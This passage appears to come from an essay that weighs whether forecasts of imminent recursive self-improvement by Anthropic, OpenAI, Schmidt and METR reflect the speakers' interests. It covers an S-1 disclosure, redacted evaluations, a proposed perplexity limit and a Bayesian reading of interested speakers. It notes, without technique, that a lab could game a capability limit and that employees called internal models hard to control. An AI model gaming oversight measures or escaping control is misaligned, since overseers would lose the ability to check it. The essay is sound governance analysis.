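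American law gives such a statement more weight than the same words in an interview. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks behind the offering if the final filing contained an important falsehood or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. Companies have more freedom with opinions and forecasts. Since the Supreme Court's *Omnicare* ruling in 2015, a company is liable for an opinion mainly if it didn't hold that opinion, included a false fact in it, or made it misleading by hiding something about its basis.

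The filing is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects the doubling. It is weaker evidence that the doubling will happen, because an honest forecast can be wrong without breaking the law. Investors who lose money often sue over dangers the company didn't mention, so a careful lawyer would rather disclose a threshold too early than too late. METR's report, which came out between the two amendments, made it riskier to say nothing.

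The filing would also be hard to prove wrong. According to Zinner, Anthropic doesn't say which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when. METR says Anthropic's redactions kept it from discussing forecasts for future models, among other material.

Marketing doesn't explain the August risk report well. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, but a company that wanted to look powerful before selling shares should have exaggerated it. Understating it would make more sense if the company wanted to avoid the duties attached to its threshold. Anthropic had both motives in August, so almost any figure would have suited one of them.

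### Schmidt's three roles

Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018. In its 2021 final report, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to compete with China in AI and called for much more government spending. He then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue that work, and it published his April 2025 talk about the dates predicted in San Francisco. An early date strengthens the case for the power stations, chips and national strategy that he has long recommended, and it would also help his investments.

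Yet Schmidt's own estimate has usually been later than the one he reports from people in San Francisco. If he only wanted to raise the value of his Anthropic shares, he could give their date as his own. But attributing it to them does let him publicise an early date without having to defend it.

Eric Schmidt's position affects his information more clearly than his estimate. He hasn't run Google since 2011, so much of what he knows about frontier research comes from the people he meets. Many of them run companies or want to start one, and someone who hopes he will invest is unlikely to tell him that progress will be slow. He says that everyone he knows in San Francisco believes superintelligence will come soon, but the people he knows may not be representative of the city's researchers.

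### Forecasters and evaluators with a cause

The AI Futures Project relies on donations and grants rather than sales of AI models, and its leaders want AI development to slow. A forecast of 2027 gives donors and legislators a reason to act now. *AI 2027* also made its writers famous, so they have a personal interest in events following the scenario.

Their December 2025 revision is evidence against the idea that these interests determine their dates. They pushed their forecast for full coding automation back by two years or more, although this weakened their case for urgency and invited ridicule. They have since moved their dates earlier, but that is weaker evidence about their motives because it suited their cause. Kokotajlo had also acted against his financial interest when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, expecting to lose shares that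 made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition.

Salvaggio raises a similar question about METR, which he says has "close ties to the industry it monitors". He calls its report commissioned and notes that it appeared shortly before Anthropic's shares went on sale. METR took no payment for the report, but a lab may deny further access to an evaluator that offends it. METR did publicly criticise Anthropic's risk report the same day it published its own assessment. Its need for access is still a reason to read its findings with care, especially since Anthropic decided what to redact.

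### Are short timelines marketing?

A forecast of imminent RSI can attract investors, employees and customers, so readers can reasonably suspect a sales pitch. But in the autumn of 2026, company leaders also made several statements that appeared to hurt their businesses, which we wouldn't expect in a sales pitch.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, while his company was preparing to sell shares on the promise of growth. The call was less costly than it sounds because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company on its own but considers the rest of its plan for "Pacing the Frontier" useful only if the whole industry takes part. Outside shareholders don't prevent it from acting alone. The co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and the company must balance profit against a public purpose, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form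 S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The call doesn't seem to have worried investors. Anthropic sold its shares for $83, above the $70 to $78 it had expected, the Milwaukee Sun reported.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The yardstick they suggested, which came from Pachocki, is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

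perplexity = 1 / (typical probability the model gave to each token that came next)

A model that gives the correct next token an average probability of 1/8, using the geometric mean, has a perplexity of 8. A better model might have a perplexity of 7.

Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that labs could easily game it and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. If two models both had a perplexity of 7, but a lab had also trained one of them on millions of programming problems, that model would be far better at AI research. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and still approach RSI.

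If Kaplan is right, OpenAI offered to accept a limit that might barely restrict it. That supports the marketing explanation, but too weakly to confirm it, because Pachocki believes that intelligence comes mainly from training on larger computers, and someone who sincerely believed that might well choose perplexity. Kaplan also works for a competitor, although he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate.

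Rules can also favour the companies that propose them. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape regulation in its own interest. If audits cost every lab $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.04% of the roughly $131 billion it had on hand before its share offering, by Mowshowitz's count. Richard Socher's start-up would spend almost 8% of the $650 million it raised each year the audits continued. A limit on how capable models may be would affect the leading companies differently, because the best lab would have to stop first while its rivals caught up. So there is more reason to suspect self-interest when a leading lab proposes costly audits than when it proposes a limit that would hold it back.

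Employees' doubts are harder to explain as marketing. On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted training to stop. Their claim that these models are far more powerful than the public ones flatters the companies. But they also said the models are hard to control, and a company earns nothing from customers on a model it can't release. Many of these employees probably own shares, so they could lose money too.

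Marketing probably affects how companies word their forecasts and when they announce them. It explains much less about why people expect RSI soon, since many of them predicted it before they had anything to sell, and some keep saying things that could cost them money.

### Reading an interested speaker

An interest makes a statement less informative without making it false. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance of RSI by the end of 2028. An executive who is raising money would predict it 90% of the time if it were coming, and 60% of the time if it weren't. A critic whose career depends on doubting it would predict it 60% of the time if it were coming, and 10% if it weren't. Each prediction would change the estimate by a different amount:

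- after the executive's prediction: 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%
- after the critic's prediction: 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 86%

The executive's prediction still raises the estimate slightly, so it would be a mistake to assume the opposite of whatever an executive says.

A reader looking for statements against interest first has to decide what the interest is, and Anthropic's August figure shows how easy that is to get wrong. The company made a clearer statement against interest ten days before its shares began trading. It said that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not seem close to a threshold in its policy for a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A company trying only to excite investors would have had little reason to say so.

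Some forecasts depend more than others on who made them. Most of Clark's argument for 2028 would hold up if an unknown person had made it, but Pachocki's "strong expectation" rests on internal results that an unknown person wouldn't have. Anthropic's November determination depends almost entirely on trust in the company, because it hasn't published the forecasts it relied on.

The most useful comparison is between people with different jobs who have seen the same data. METR and Anthropic's researchers both had access to the private version of the August risk report. Zinner reports that most of the relevant people in both groups leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed its threshold by 15 July, although METR considered it plausible that it had. Cotra, who works at METR but had seen only the public version of its later assessment, concluded in early November that Anthropic had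 crossed the threshold. Four days later Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, but only on the basis of expected progress. Outsiders could check that judgement if Anthropic published the forecasts behind it after releasing the models they describe, when the forecasts would be much less useful to a competitor.
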